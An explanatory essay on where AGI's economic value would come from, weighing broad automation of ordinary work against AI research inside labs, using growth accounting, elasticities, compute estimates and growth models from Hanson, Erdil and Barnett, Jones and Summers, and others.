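# Where the economic value of AGI would come from: automating work across the economy or doing research inside an AI lab

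## The two pictures of advanced AI and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at about human level or better. Most writing about AGI is about when it will arrive and whether people could keep control of it. A narrower disagreement, often between people who agree that AGI is coming, is about which kind of work would account for most of its economic value.

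Suppose a company has just finished training such a system. Because the system is software, many instances can run at the same time, and the company could hire it out to a million firms to answer their customers, keep their accounts and write their programs. The company could instead keep the system to itself and use it to develop the next one. The system would propose design changes, write the code for trial runs, read the results and start again. A company can also do both. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was also doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. But the two uses compete for chips, which cost money and take time to build.

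The broad-deployment view is that most of AGI's value comes from copies (running instances of a trained model) doing ordinary work across the economy. The lab-first view is that the decisive use of AGI is research inside AI companies, with wider effects following from it. Some of the disagreement arises because "decisive" and "most valuable" mean different things. Someone can believe both that AI research would matter most for what happens next and that it would make up a small part of the value of everything AI ever does.

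Automating work across the economy and doing research inside an AI lab draw on the same hardware. Training compute is the computation a company uses to create a model, and inference compute is the computation it uses to run copies of the finished model. Training takes a lot of computation up front, but running each copy takes far less, so the same hardware can run many copies. Experimental compute is the computation used for trial runs that test research ideas. Customers never use most of the models these runs produce. The more hardware a company uses for inference, the less it has for experiments.

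### Copies on both sides

The lab-first view, like the broad-deployment view, involves many AI workers, but each is exceptionally capable. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It works through a computer as a remote employee does, takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment although it has no body. The resources used to train it can then run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His standard is stricter than the usual one for AGI, a term he dislikes, because it requires more skill than the most capable people have. *The Adolescence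 of Technology*, his 2026 essay, repeats the definition.

So both pictures involve copies, but they differ in where the copies work and what they work on. Amodei's definition doesn't specify either. His geniuses could staff help desks and law offices, look for new drugs, or all work on the next model. "Research" also covers two kinds of work in this debate. A copy that designs drugs for a pharmaceutical company does research, but it works in the wider economy and produces a drug. The lab-first view is about AI research, which produces better or cheaper copies. An argument about one kind of research may fail for the other.

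The lone machine belongs to an older and more extreme version of the lab-first view. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects several years of argument about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a small team finds some deep new insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI then improves itself far past everyone else. Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such scenarios were common a decade or two earlier. Critics of the lab-first view sometimes have this picture in mind, and their objections to it are often good. But someone can doubt that a few people in a basement could overtake the world and still think that a company with enormous datacentres could speed up its own research by putting many copies of its AI to work on it.

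### Three senses of value

People in this debate use "value" in at least three senses. The first is total output, the worth of everything an economy produces in a year, whoever ends up with it. The second is the owner's revenue, which is what customers pay the company that owns the system. The third is strategic power, the ability to outdo rival firms or states, which a firm or state can have even without selling anything.

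Research often adds a lot to economic output but brings little revenue to the firm that does it. Competitors copy its discoveries and customers get better goods for the same money, so much of the benefit goes to others. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this point in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They conclude that AI companies have less reason to use their systems for research than its value to society would suggest. The point is weaker for AI research, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train models can sell the better models itself for as long as it keeps the method secret.

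Automating ordinary work can also raise output without bringing AI companies much revenue. If five companies offer equally good AI accountants, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of computing. Firms everywhere then get cheap accounting and total output rises, but none of the five companies earns much.

A firm can gain strategic power while adding little to national output and selling little. The economist Robin Hanson opened his collected debate with Yudkowsky in 2008 by imagining a firm called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It emerges only when its costs have fallen so far that it could enter and dominate most industries. Until then, it would add almost nothing to national output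 and have very low sales. Hanson used the example to ask what could make anyone believe in such a firm. Yudkowsky replied that he would distrust UberTool if its people talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in the plan would not talk that way.

A similar sense of value has since entered policy debate. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's warning that a country of geniuses in a datacentre may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. That is a judgement about power, which sales figures don't measure. By contrast, a copy that answers telephones for a retailer may earn its owner a steady income and save the retailer a good deal of money, but it gives neither of them much power over a rival who can rent the same thing.

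Total output also leaves out much of what people want from AI. A cheap cure for a common cancer might extend many lives by decades but add little to national income. Someone who calls medical research the best use of AGI may be thinking of those lives, in which case an estimate of its share of economic growth would not address their claim.

### How the argument developed

The lab-first idea is the older of the two in the AI literature. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected that people would need to make only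 the first ultraintelligent machine, because machines would design all later ones. Yudkowsky began a 2013 technical report with this passage. Its influence is easy to understand because the first steps of the argument are hard to fault, but they don't establish how quickly machines would improve. Even if a machine were better than people at designing machines, each improvement might be harder than the last, or the machine might have to wait months for hardware.

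Hanson came to the subject from growth economics and made his case for broad deployment many years before the current AI boom. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over human jobs, and found growth about ten times faster once machines do most jobs. He argued more plainly in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that repeatedly improving one part of a complex system brings diminishing gains to the whole, so no advance within one small sector could transform an economy's growth. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output. He saw human labour as the thing to replace because human time and attention are scarce everywhere, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

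Hanson's machines were emulations, computer models of scanned human brains, and he expected later copies to cost a tiny fraction of the first. He forecast rapid growth even if the machines never got smarter, as long as they could do most mental work as well as people do. He also thought most small innovations come from the people who build and use things, and relatively few from research laboratories, so wide use would itself be a source of progress. A defender of the lab-first view can fairly reply to the point about small sectors that AI research, unlike mining or construction, produces labour that can work in all the other sectors, even though it is a small sector by spending.

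Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where innovation comes from. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who led a team in the 1960s that built better computer tools partly in order to build still better ones. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and gave a famous demonstration in 1968. It came about as close to UberTool as anyone had, but it did not take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly and directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, and that an AI rewriting its own code would improve its ability to make further improvements.

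By 2011, when Hanson and Yudkowsky met at the trading firm Jane Street, they had narrowed their dispute to whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate a larger part of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson pointed to Edinburgh, which gained from being early in the Industrial Revolution but still needed a large economy around it. Others could also copy its methods. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects at the time shared little and tended to write their own code, much as separate species don't exchange genes. Hanson thought there was only a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, but he was glad somebody was working on the possibility.

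They also disagreed about how much growth the scenario required. Hanson took it to mean that one AI would gain more than twenty orders of magnitude in capability within about a week, with capability measured by something like economic product. Yudkowsky rejected that reading. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky defining "fast" as weeks or hours, but elsewhere in the exchange he wrote that a rise over two years would still be enough for his argument. The basement setting looks less plausible now, since systems like the one in Amodei's definition need datacentres with room for millions of copies. Whether the gains from AI research would stay with whoever makes them first is still unresolved.

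*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, kept the research loop but dropped the lone machine. It described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, vision and engineering design, that includes the service of developing new services. Drexler argued that if AI can eventually automate or speed up every human task, it can speed up all of AI research, because the remaining work of that research consists of human tasks. People and specialised tools improve the technology step by step, and the tools get better as they do, so no system has to rewrite itself. Drexler thought this process could take place in one dominant organisation or across many.

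Drexler's example of self-driving cars also suggests that the choice between laboratory and economy is less stark. A company that pools the experience of a thousand cars gathers it a thousand times faster than one car could, spreads the cost of training across them, and sends the improved software back to every car. The deployed copies contribute to research by gathering this experience, and a company that kept every copy in the lab would lose what they could have learned outside. How much this matters depends on the skill. Learning to drive requires experience on roads, but a copy that writes better training code can often check its work on the company's own machines.

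Amodei only partly fits the lab-first view, even though his 2024 essay gave the research picture its best slogan. Most of the research he discusses is in biology and medicine, where he thinks the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers. He discusses AI research only in a footnote, where he writes that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might imagine because factors other than intelligence will come to limit it.

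Erdil and Barnett set out the opposing case in their March 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They argue that most of AI's economic value will at every stage come from automating ordinary labour across the economy rather than from research. Their reason is that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs, which together are worth much more.

They name Amodei's essay as an example of the view they reject, but it only partly fits. Amodei chose his five subjects for their potential to improve human life directly, not to estimate shares of economic growth. He set aside robotics, manufacturing and energy, though he said AI would help there too. The disagreement over AI research is more direct, although Amodei's position in a footnote is closer to his critics' than to Good's.

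### The economic terms

Much of the later argument turns on a few ideas from economics, and the bakery will do for most of them. A production function is a rule that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs: so many bakers, so many ovens and a given standard of recipe yield so many loaves a day. Hanson used a common form of it,

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where Y is output, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including buildings, machines and education. A is the general level of technology: when A rises, the same inputs yield more.

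Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. If one per cent more bakers produce half a per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.5. In a function of this form, doubling the bread would take four times as many bakers.

Hanson counted machines as labour by writing L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. The broad-deployment view is mostly that U grows as copies join the workforce, which raises output. People with the lab-first view expect the first large change to be in the quality and price of the machines themselves. Hanson's simplest model cannot be used to choose between these views, because he set the pace of technological progress outside the model, where research could not affect it. In one variant he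 let technology improve with experience, but that experience came from production.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A baker who runs out of butter can often use margarine, so the elasticity between those two is high. It is low between flour and yeast, because extra flour does very little for a baker who has no yeast. When the elasticity is above one, a producer with enough of one input could manage without the other. At exactly one, as in Hanson's formula, more of a single input always raises output, though by less and less. Below one, the scarce input limits how much output can rise, however much of the other is added.

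Take a baker who works alone, kneads a batch for an hour and then minds the oven for an hour. If k is the number of batches the baker could knead in an hour and b the number the baker could bake, output per hour is

1 / (1/k + 1/b)

which has an elasticity of substitution of one half. With k and b both equal to one, the baker finishes half a batch an hour. A machine that kneads instantly raises that to one batch an hour, and no further improvement in kneading will ever raise it again.

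A bottleneck is a task or input that stays scarce and limits the total however abundant everything else becomes. Amodei uses the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing from hiring more pilots. He says a "country of geniuses" could be limited by slow experiments, missing data, laws and habits, and physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time. For example, a researcher who has to wait for animal trials this year might invent a test that doesn't need animals. In AI research, the input most likely to run short is compute for experiments. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of how far clever ideas can substitute for it.

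## What growth accounts say about research and ordinary labour

The strongest numerical evidence for the broad-deployment view comes from past growth. Erdil and Barnett argue in their Epoch AI essay that research produced only about a fifth of recent growth in American labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. They use growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth into the part that comes from more or better inputs and the part that remains. If research had produced most of the past growth in rich countries, a machine that does research would look like the most valuable kind to own.

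### How statisticians divide up growth

A bakery can produce more bread per hour of work if each baker has more ovens, if the bakers are more experienced, or if somebody finds a better way to use the same ovens and bakers. National statisticians divide growth in output per hour similarly. They calculate capital's contribution by multiplying growth in capital per hour worked by capital's share of total costs, because a firm that tries to keep its costs down will pay for an input roughly in proportion to what it adds to output. They make a similar adjustment for labour composition, which covers the age, education and sex of the workforce. They attribute the remaining growth to total factor productivity.

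The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that labour productivity in American private business outside farming grew by 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2024. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, labour composition 0.3 and total factor productivity 0.9. (The parts add up to 2.1 because of rounding.) Total factor productivity is the remainder, so it includes better organisation, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as technology. For example, a bakery chain that moves staff from its least productive shop to its most productive one raises its total factor productivity without discovering anything.

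Erdil and Barnett look at 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year and total factor productivity by about 0.8%. They attribute 0.2 points a year to research by private firms and about the same to public research. The combined 0.4 points is half the growth in total factor productivity and about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Capital deepening accounts for about half of labour productivity growth, and they attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

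The figure for private research matches the bureau's, but the bureau did not measure it in the way it measures hours or machinery. Its formula, which appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), is

contribution = ρ × ΔR / Y

where ΔR is the year's increase in the stock of past research, Y is the previous year's output and ρ is the rate of return on research. The bureau assumes a return of 30% for private research, a figure it chose after reviewing many studies of firms, industries and individual projects. If the true return were 60%, the contribution would double.

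The 0.2 points also cover only spillovers, the benefits that reach firms other than the one that did the research. If a drug company develops a treatment and a competitor uses the knowledge to make a better one, the second treatment is a spillover. The first company's own earnings appear elsewhere in the accounts, as a return on the capital and labour it used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts research as an asset that firms own, and this capital adds another 0.1 points. Private research therefore contributes about 0.3 points in total.

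For public research, Erdil and Barnett rely on Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023). *The Returns to Government R&D* examines the postwar research budgets of five federal agencies. It identifies large funding changes that the state of the economy was unlikely to have caused, and tracks productivity for 15 years after each one. When funding for non-defence research rose, productivity climbed slowly, with a clear effect only after eight years or more. The study could not establish any effect for defence research. Erdil and Barnett took from the 2023 version that public research accounts for a quarter of growth in total factor productivity. The December 2025 version lowers the share to a fifth, but it still puts the contribution at 0.19 points a year for both 1990–2009 and 2010–21, so the estimate of 0.2 still holds.

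The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own estimate for public research is much lower. *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018) gives 0.05 points a year for 1987–2016, because the bureau assumes a return of only 10%. It reasoned that much government and university research has no commercial use, although the one broad study available to it found public research about as productive as private. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140% to 210%, on a smaller stock of research that excludes defence. Their evidence is better because they looked at what happened after funding changed, whereas the bureau chose a cautious figure.

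The total is about 0.25 percentage points, or an eighth of labour productivity growth, using the bureau's low figure for public research and counting only spillovers from private research. It rises to about 0.5 points, or a quarter, using the higher public figure and including the direct returns to private research. A fifth is a fair summary of the current accounts.

Erdil and Barnett also compare their shares of growth with spending. Capital deepening contributes about five times as much to growth as private research does, and the United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research. They would expect these ratios to match if returns diminish equally steeply for capital and research. But the match supports their shares less than it seems to, because their figure for private research consists of benefits to other firms. Investors have little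 reason to consider those benefits, so spending need not reflect them.

### What a doubling would do

Shares of past growth don't directly show what would happen if AI made one input abundant, so Erdil and Barnett use elasticities. They put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at about 0.6 and think it is probably about five times the elasticity with respect to research, which would then be about 0.12.

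As a partial check, Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.06 for the stock of non-defence government research. If the elasticity for private research is about the same, as Erdil and Barnett's shares suggest, the two sum to about 0.12.

Erdil and Barnett also give a higher figure for the research elasticity, about 0.3, which assumes that research is the only source of growth in total factor productivity. They consider that assumption unsupported. They calculate the figure from the results of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research effort it takes to keep technology improving.

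If copies of an AI did as much ordinary work as all of today's workers, while the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same, effective labour would double and output would rise by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52. If research effort doubled instead, output would eventually rise by a factor of 2^0.12, or about 1.09. The table gives the same calculation for a tenfold increase.

| Input that grows | Elasticity | Output after doubling | Output after a tenfold increase |
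|---|---|---|---|
| All labour | 0.6 | 1.52 times | 3.98 times |
| Research, from Erdil and Barnett's ratio | 0.12 | 1.09 times | 1.32 times |
| Research, from Bloom and colleagues' results | 0.3 | 1.23 times | 2.00 times |

On either figure, doubling ordinary labour is worth more than doubling research, but it needs many more AI copies. By Erdil and Barnett's figure, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. That is plausible, because total research spending is a little under 3% of national income and labour receives about 60%. They argue that the most valuable work to automate is whatever the economy spends most on, and cite the ratio as a reason to automate ordinary work. The ratio also means that doubling ordinary labour takes about 20 times as much extra work as doubling research.

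The comparison per copy therefore favours research instead. Enough copies to raise research labour by 1% would add 0.12% to output in the long run. The same copies would raise ordinary labour by 0.05%, which would add 0.03% to output. An extra copy thus adds four times as much in research as in ordinary labour, or ten times as much at the higher elasticity. These ratios probably overstate the advantage of research, because the elasticity covers laboratories and equipment as well as researchers.

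The advantage shrinks as copies move into research. If copies could do either job equally well, output would be highest when research made up 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.6), or one-sixth, of all work. At an elasticity of 0.3, the share would be one-third. Both shares are far above today's level of about one-twentieth, but most work would still be outside research. The calculation therefore supports Erdil and Barnett when copies are plentiful, but gives much less support to the idea that a society with only a few copies should start with ordinary jobs.

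### Capital that depends on new technology

The accounts treat capital deepening and research as separate sources of growth, although firms often buy machines because research has made them better or cheaper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged in its 2012 note that growth accounting identifies only proximate causes, so when new technology makes better capital possible, the whole gain is counted as capital's contribution. For example, firms' capital in computers and related equipment grew by 14.3% a year from 1987 to 2024, and by 28.6% a year in the 1990s. Firms would hardly have bought so much computing if chips had not improved since 1987.

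In standard growth theory, capital deepening would eventually stop raising output per worker without new technology, because each extra oven per baker adds less bread than the one before. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) builds on this result. If capital receives a third of income, each point of growth in total factor productivity makes enough new investment worthwhile to add another half a point to labour productivity growth. Counting that investment would raise research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.6 points, and its share of labour productivity growth from about a fifth to nearly a third.

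This correction doesn't change the ratio between the elasticities, because extra labour makes more capital worthwhile too. A bakery that doubles its staff will want more ovens. If capital has the remaining elasticity of 0.4 and grows in step with output, labour's long-run elasticity rises from 0.6 to 1 and research's from 0.12 to 0.2, so labour's is still five times research's.

Learning on the job raises a similar problem. Erdil and Barnett count it separately from research, and factories get faster with practice. But Jones and Summers note that in standard examples such as aircraft manufacturing, workers can start learning only once somebody has designed the aircraft. They also cite a Swedish ironworks at Horndal, where productivity appears to have risen without any formal investment. Only some of this learning would have happened without research, and nobody has a good way to tell how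 much.

### Gains that last

Suppose a country stops all research for one year and then carries on exactly where it left off. Jones and Summers use this thought experiment to work out what research is worth. The country saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. Their formula for the ratio of benefit to cost is

(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x / y is research spending as a share of output. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research at 2.7% of output, the ratio is 13.3. On average, then, a dollar of research would bring $13.30 of benefits in today's money.

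That calculation attributes all growth in income per person to research, a claim that Erdil and Barnett reject. Jones and Summers consider several corrections. If benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If society must also pay for all the capital deepening that goes with growth, each dollar of combined spending on research and capital returns $4.00. They find it hard to get a return below $4 even on very conservative assumptions.

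But under those assumptions, research, or research and investment together, still accounts for most growth. If research accounts for a fifth of growth, the baseline return is about $2.70, or about $1 with a 20-year delay. Research can therefore account for a small share of growth and still be an excellent investment, if its benefits don't take decades to arrive.

A copy of an AGI that does bookkeeping adds to output only while it runs, but if a copy finds a better way to make steel, the method stays in use after the copy stops. In that sense, more labour raises the level of output once, while research produces gains that build on one another.

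The contrast is smaller if new ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If research in general is like this, a permanent doubling of research effort speeds up growth only temporarily, but leaves output on a higher path. The elasticity of 0.3 describes that higher path, so it already includes the lasting effect of research.

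Research's long-run elasticity depends heavily on how research effort is measured. In the growth model that Jones and Summers use for their later calculations, this elasticity equals the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put these rates at 1.8% and 2% a year, which gives an elasticity of 0.9, close to labour's long-run value of 1. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that research effort has grown more than three times as fast as productivity. Jones and Summers measure the growth of research effort by the growth of the American labour force, but the history of chips suggests that research effort has grown much faster than the labour force. So 0.3 is more believable than 0.9, though it is still an uncertain basis for a forecast.

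### When research becomes cheap

All these figures come from a world in which researchers are expensive and their numbers change slowly. Jones and Summers distinguish the average return on research from the return on additional research, which they estimate at between $3.70 and $11.40 per dollar. The estimate depends on how quickly extra researchers start to duplicate one another's work and how much old discoveries help with new ones. In the least favourable case, doubling research effort in a given year would produce only 17% more innovation. If a company put a million copies of an AGI on one problem, most of them might repeat the same few ideas.

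Cheap research could also make new kinds of projects worthwhile. A firm won't pay chemists to test thousands of unlikely compounds for a rare disease, but it might assign copies of an AGI to read everything relevant and pick out the few compounds worth testing. Past averages contain little information about projects that were too expensive to try.

Labour's elasticity of 0.6 could also change. It reflects the large share of income that workers receive while their time is scarce, and growth models with full automation let that share change as AI copies take over jobs. Still, payrolls measure fairly directly what ordinary labour contributes today, while estimates for research depend on much longer chains of inference.

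Erdil and Barnett accept that the data might understate the value of research. Firms may spend little on it because others get most of the benefit and because rival teams duplicate one another's work. But they think so many other things make total factor productivity vary across countries and periods that research can't explain most of its growth. This is a good reason to doubt that research explains nearly everything, but it is less helpful for deciding whether research explains a fifth or a third.

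### Health and the wider meaning of progress

Longer lives have been worth a great deal, but national income mostly leaves that value out. American life expectancy rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018. Jones and Summers cite an estimate that the yearly gains from longer lives have been worth more than the growth in everything people buy. About 30% of American research spending goes to medicine and health, and the accounts include the cost of that research but leave out much of what it achieves. Ordinary work deserves some of the credit for longer lives, since people had to lay water pipes and nurse patients. But engineers built clean water systems partly because researchers had learned how germs spread disease.

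When Barnett posted the Epoch AI essay on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, a reader asked whether solving ageing, curing all disease and solving energy would be worth more than broad automation, even to Barnett personally. Barnett replied that the reader had mistaken the claim, which was that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour everywhere else. That claim does not imply that technological progress matters less than other things, because progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the many people who help to run experiments and put inventions to use.

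In a 2016 survey across 28 countries that Jones and Summers cite, firms reported that formal research made up only 55% of their innovation spending. Most of the rest went on equipment, machinery and software. A new cancer drug needs factories, trial nurses and delivery drivers as well as chemists, and copies of an AGI could help with all of that work.

The reply doesn't fully answer the reader's objection, though, because Barnett still measures value by output. The reply is also consistent with new technology driving most growth while formal research is credited with only a modest part of it. Many people who say that AI's greatest benefit will be scientific progress may have this possibility in mind.

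### Why the inventor sees so little of the value

An invention benefits rivals who copy it, customers who get better goods for the same money, and later inventors who build on it. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated American firms' profits from innovation and concluded that they were a minuscule fraction of the social returns to technological advance.

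Research can still pay well. Jones and Summers cite a review that puts firms' own returns on research at 20% to 30% a year. For 37 industrial innovations, the median return to society was 71%, although researchers tend to choose successful innovations for studies of this kind. A firm can make a good profit on a small research budget while keeping very little of the invention's value to everyone who ever uses it.

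The revenue of an AI company that rents out copies of its AI depends on what customers will pay. A business might pay for an AI bookkeeper up to roughly what it would otherwise spend on a human one, and the total wage bill outside research is about 20 times the wage bill for research. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn more from systems that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office work than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models for biologists. The wider social returns to research add little to the company's revenue, because a drug firm that rents an AI chemist won't pay for benefits that will go to its competitors.

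Research is usually worth more to the public than to its owner, but research on AI may be an exception. One reason is that a company can keep its methods secret. Another possible reason is what economists call "business stealing", in which an innovator gains mainly by taking customers from others. Jones and Summers describe a firm that learns to make a machine slightly more cheaply than its rivals and takes over the market, although society saves very little. An AI company whose next model is slightly better than a competitor's could be in the same position.

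## What happens to output when trained systems can be copied into most jobs

A company pays to train a model once, and after that each extra copy costs only the hardware and electricity to run it, whereas every additional human accountant has to spend years learning the job. Economists have modeled economies in which copies could do most jobs, and their estimates of growth range from slightly above today's 2% a year to more than 20%. The low estimates come mostly from assuming that people will stay essential for some of the work for a long time.

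### How many copies one company could run

Suppose a company's hardware can perform 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) in 100 days, and the company has just used it for a training run of that size. Suppose also that the finished model needs 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so if the company used all of this hardware to run copies, it would get

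10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6) / (2 × 10^11) ≈ 58 million tokens a second

That is enough for about 1.2 million copies producing 50 tokens a second each.

These inputs are illustrative. A company that spread the same training over 200 days would need half as much hardware, and could then run only half as many copies on it. Doubling the operations needed per token would also halve the number of copies. Chips also tend to use less of their capacity when generating text than when training a model, because they spend much of the time fetching the model from memory.

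Even an exact count of copies would be a poor guide to how many workers they could replace. A copy generating fifty tokens a second writes more than ten times as fast as people talk, so it might do the work of several people. But it might also write thousands of tokens of reasoning to settle something an experienced worker sees at a glance.

Some economists estimate how many people AI could replace by comparing the computing power of chips with that of brains. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, uses an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) cites a lower figure for computing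 power (10^21 operations a second for the whole economy) and a higher one for the brain (10^16 to 10^18). On those figures, all existing computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people.

Estimates of how many copies could run range from 1,000 to ten million. The total computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow 10,000-fold in about 11 years, enough to cover the gap between the lowest and highest estimates. Until then, which estimate is right matters a good deal, because the elasticities in the last section favour using a few thousand copies for research, but using most of them in ordinary jobs if there are tens of millions.

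### Why doubling the hardware more than doubles output

In *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that an AI workforce has increasing returns to scale. A company that doubles its hardware can run twice as many copies, which doubles output. It can also use the extra hardware to train a better model, and then every copy produces more. By contrast, spending twice as much on one pupil's education improves only one worker.

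The argument needs two assumptions. One is that running twice as many copies of a given model doubles output. The other is that a company can use more training compute and less inference compute, or the reverse, and get the same result. For example, it can train a small model for longer than usual, which costs more at the start but makes every copy cheaper to run. Or it can save on training, run the weaker model many times on each problem and keep the best answer. If T is training compute and I is inference compute, the two assumptions together imply that output is proportional to

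I × T^c

where c measures how much inference compute a company saves by training more. If c is 1, ten times as much training compute allows the company to produce the same output with a tenth of the inference compute. Erdil and Besiroglu think c is around 1, though they are quite uncertain about it. Doubling both kinds of compute would then raise output fourfold. If c were 0.5, output would rise 2.8-fold.

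This can't go on forever. The known methods for exchanging one kind of compute for the other work only over a few orders of magnitude, and at some point more training stops improving a model at a particular task, as when an AI already keeps a shop's books without mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the effect on prices at first, although a company that produced four times as much legal advice would have to charge less for it.

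The formula suggests that building better models and deploying more copies of them each make the other more valuable, even though they compete for compute. If c is 1, a company with a fixed amount of compute gets the most output by using half for each. But for building models, the formula counts only the compute used in training, not the experiments that researchers run to find out how to train them.

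Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a toy economy in which AI copies make computer chips and all output goes into making more chips. Each time the number of chips doubles, the amount of training doubles too, so the growth rate keeps rising, which is explosive growth in the formal sense. The chips never wear out, and output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, so the example mostly shows how the feedback would work.

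### When machines build machines

Output could grow very fast even if the models never improved. Today, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less to output than the one before. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, investment would expand the supply of labor along with everything else, and a shortage of workers would no longer slow growth.

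Let A be the output that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, s the share of output that people save and invest, and d the share of machines that wears out each year. If K is the total stock of machines, then K grows each year by sAK − dK, the equation that Trammell and Korinek use. Dividing by K gives the growth rate

g = s × A − d

The table assumes that people save 25% of output and that 5% of machines wear out each year.

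| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Time a machine takes to produce its own cost | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.32 | 3.1 years | 3% |
| $0.60 | 1.7 years | 10% |
| $1.00 | 1 year | 20% |
| $1.40 | 8.6 months | 30% |

The top row is close to present conditions. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its growth model with $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, or $0.40 of yearly output per dollar of capital. So complete automation alone would not bring 30% growth. Machines would also have to produce output worth their own cost in under nine months.

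That seems achievable for copies that replace well-paid people. A server that cost $50,000 and did $70,000 worth of office work a year would meet the standard. But office work is expensive because people who can do it are scarce, and its price would fall as copies multiplied. A fully automated economy would also need power stations, mines and roads, which take much longer to pay for themselves. The right value of A is therefore very uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on it.

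Growth of 30% a year is explosive in the informal sense, at about ten times the present rate or more, but the rate in this calculation is constant. It would rise only if machines got better at making machines, like the robots Trammell and Korinek describe, which double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. That improvement would have to come from some kind of research.

Machines don't have to do every job for capital to grow this fast, as long as they can do all the jobs involved in making more machines. Suppose people are still needed to produce consumer goods and services, and a 1% increase in machines raises output in those industries by a third of a percent. If the stock of machines grew by 30% a year, consumption would grow by 10%. But if machines were a poor substitute for people in those industries, consumption would soon grow only as fast as the people in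 them became more productive.

Machines can't make more land either. Trammell and Korinek don't expect natural resources to stop growth soon, since they receive less than 5% of income and people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate sunlight delivers it. But if land receives even 5% of income and machines do all the work, adding machines eventually stops raising output unless technology improves. Each percentage point of growth in total factor productivity then supports 20 points of output growth, compared with 1.5 points in an economy where capital receives a third of income. If productivity grew at the recent American rate of 0.9% a year, output would grow by 18% a year. Growth would stop without research, even though research would still account for few of the jobs.

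### Automating research on its own

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth. They are less certain about automating research alone, which might have little effect in the long run or might raise growth more than anything else.

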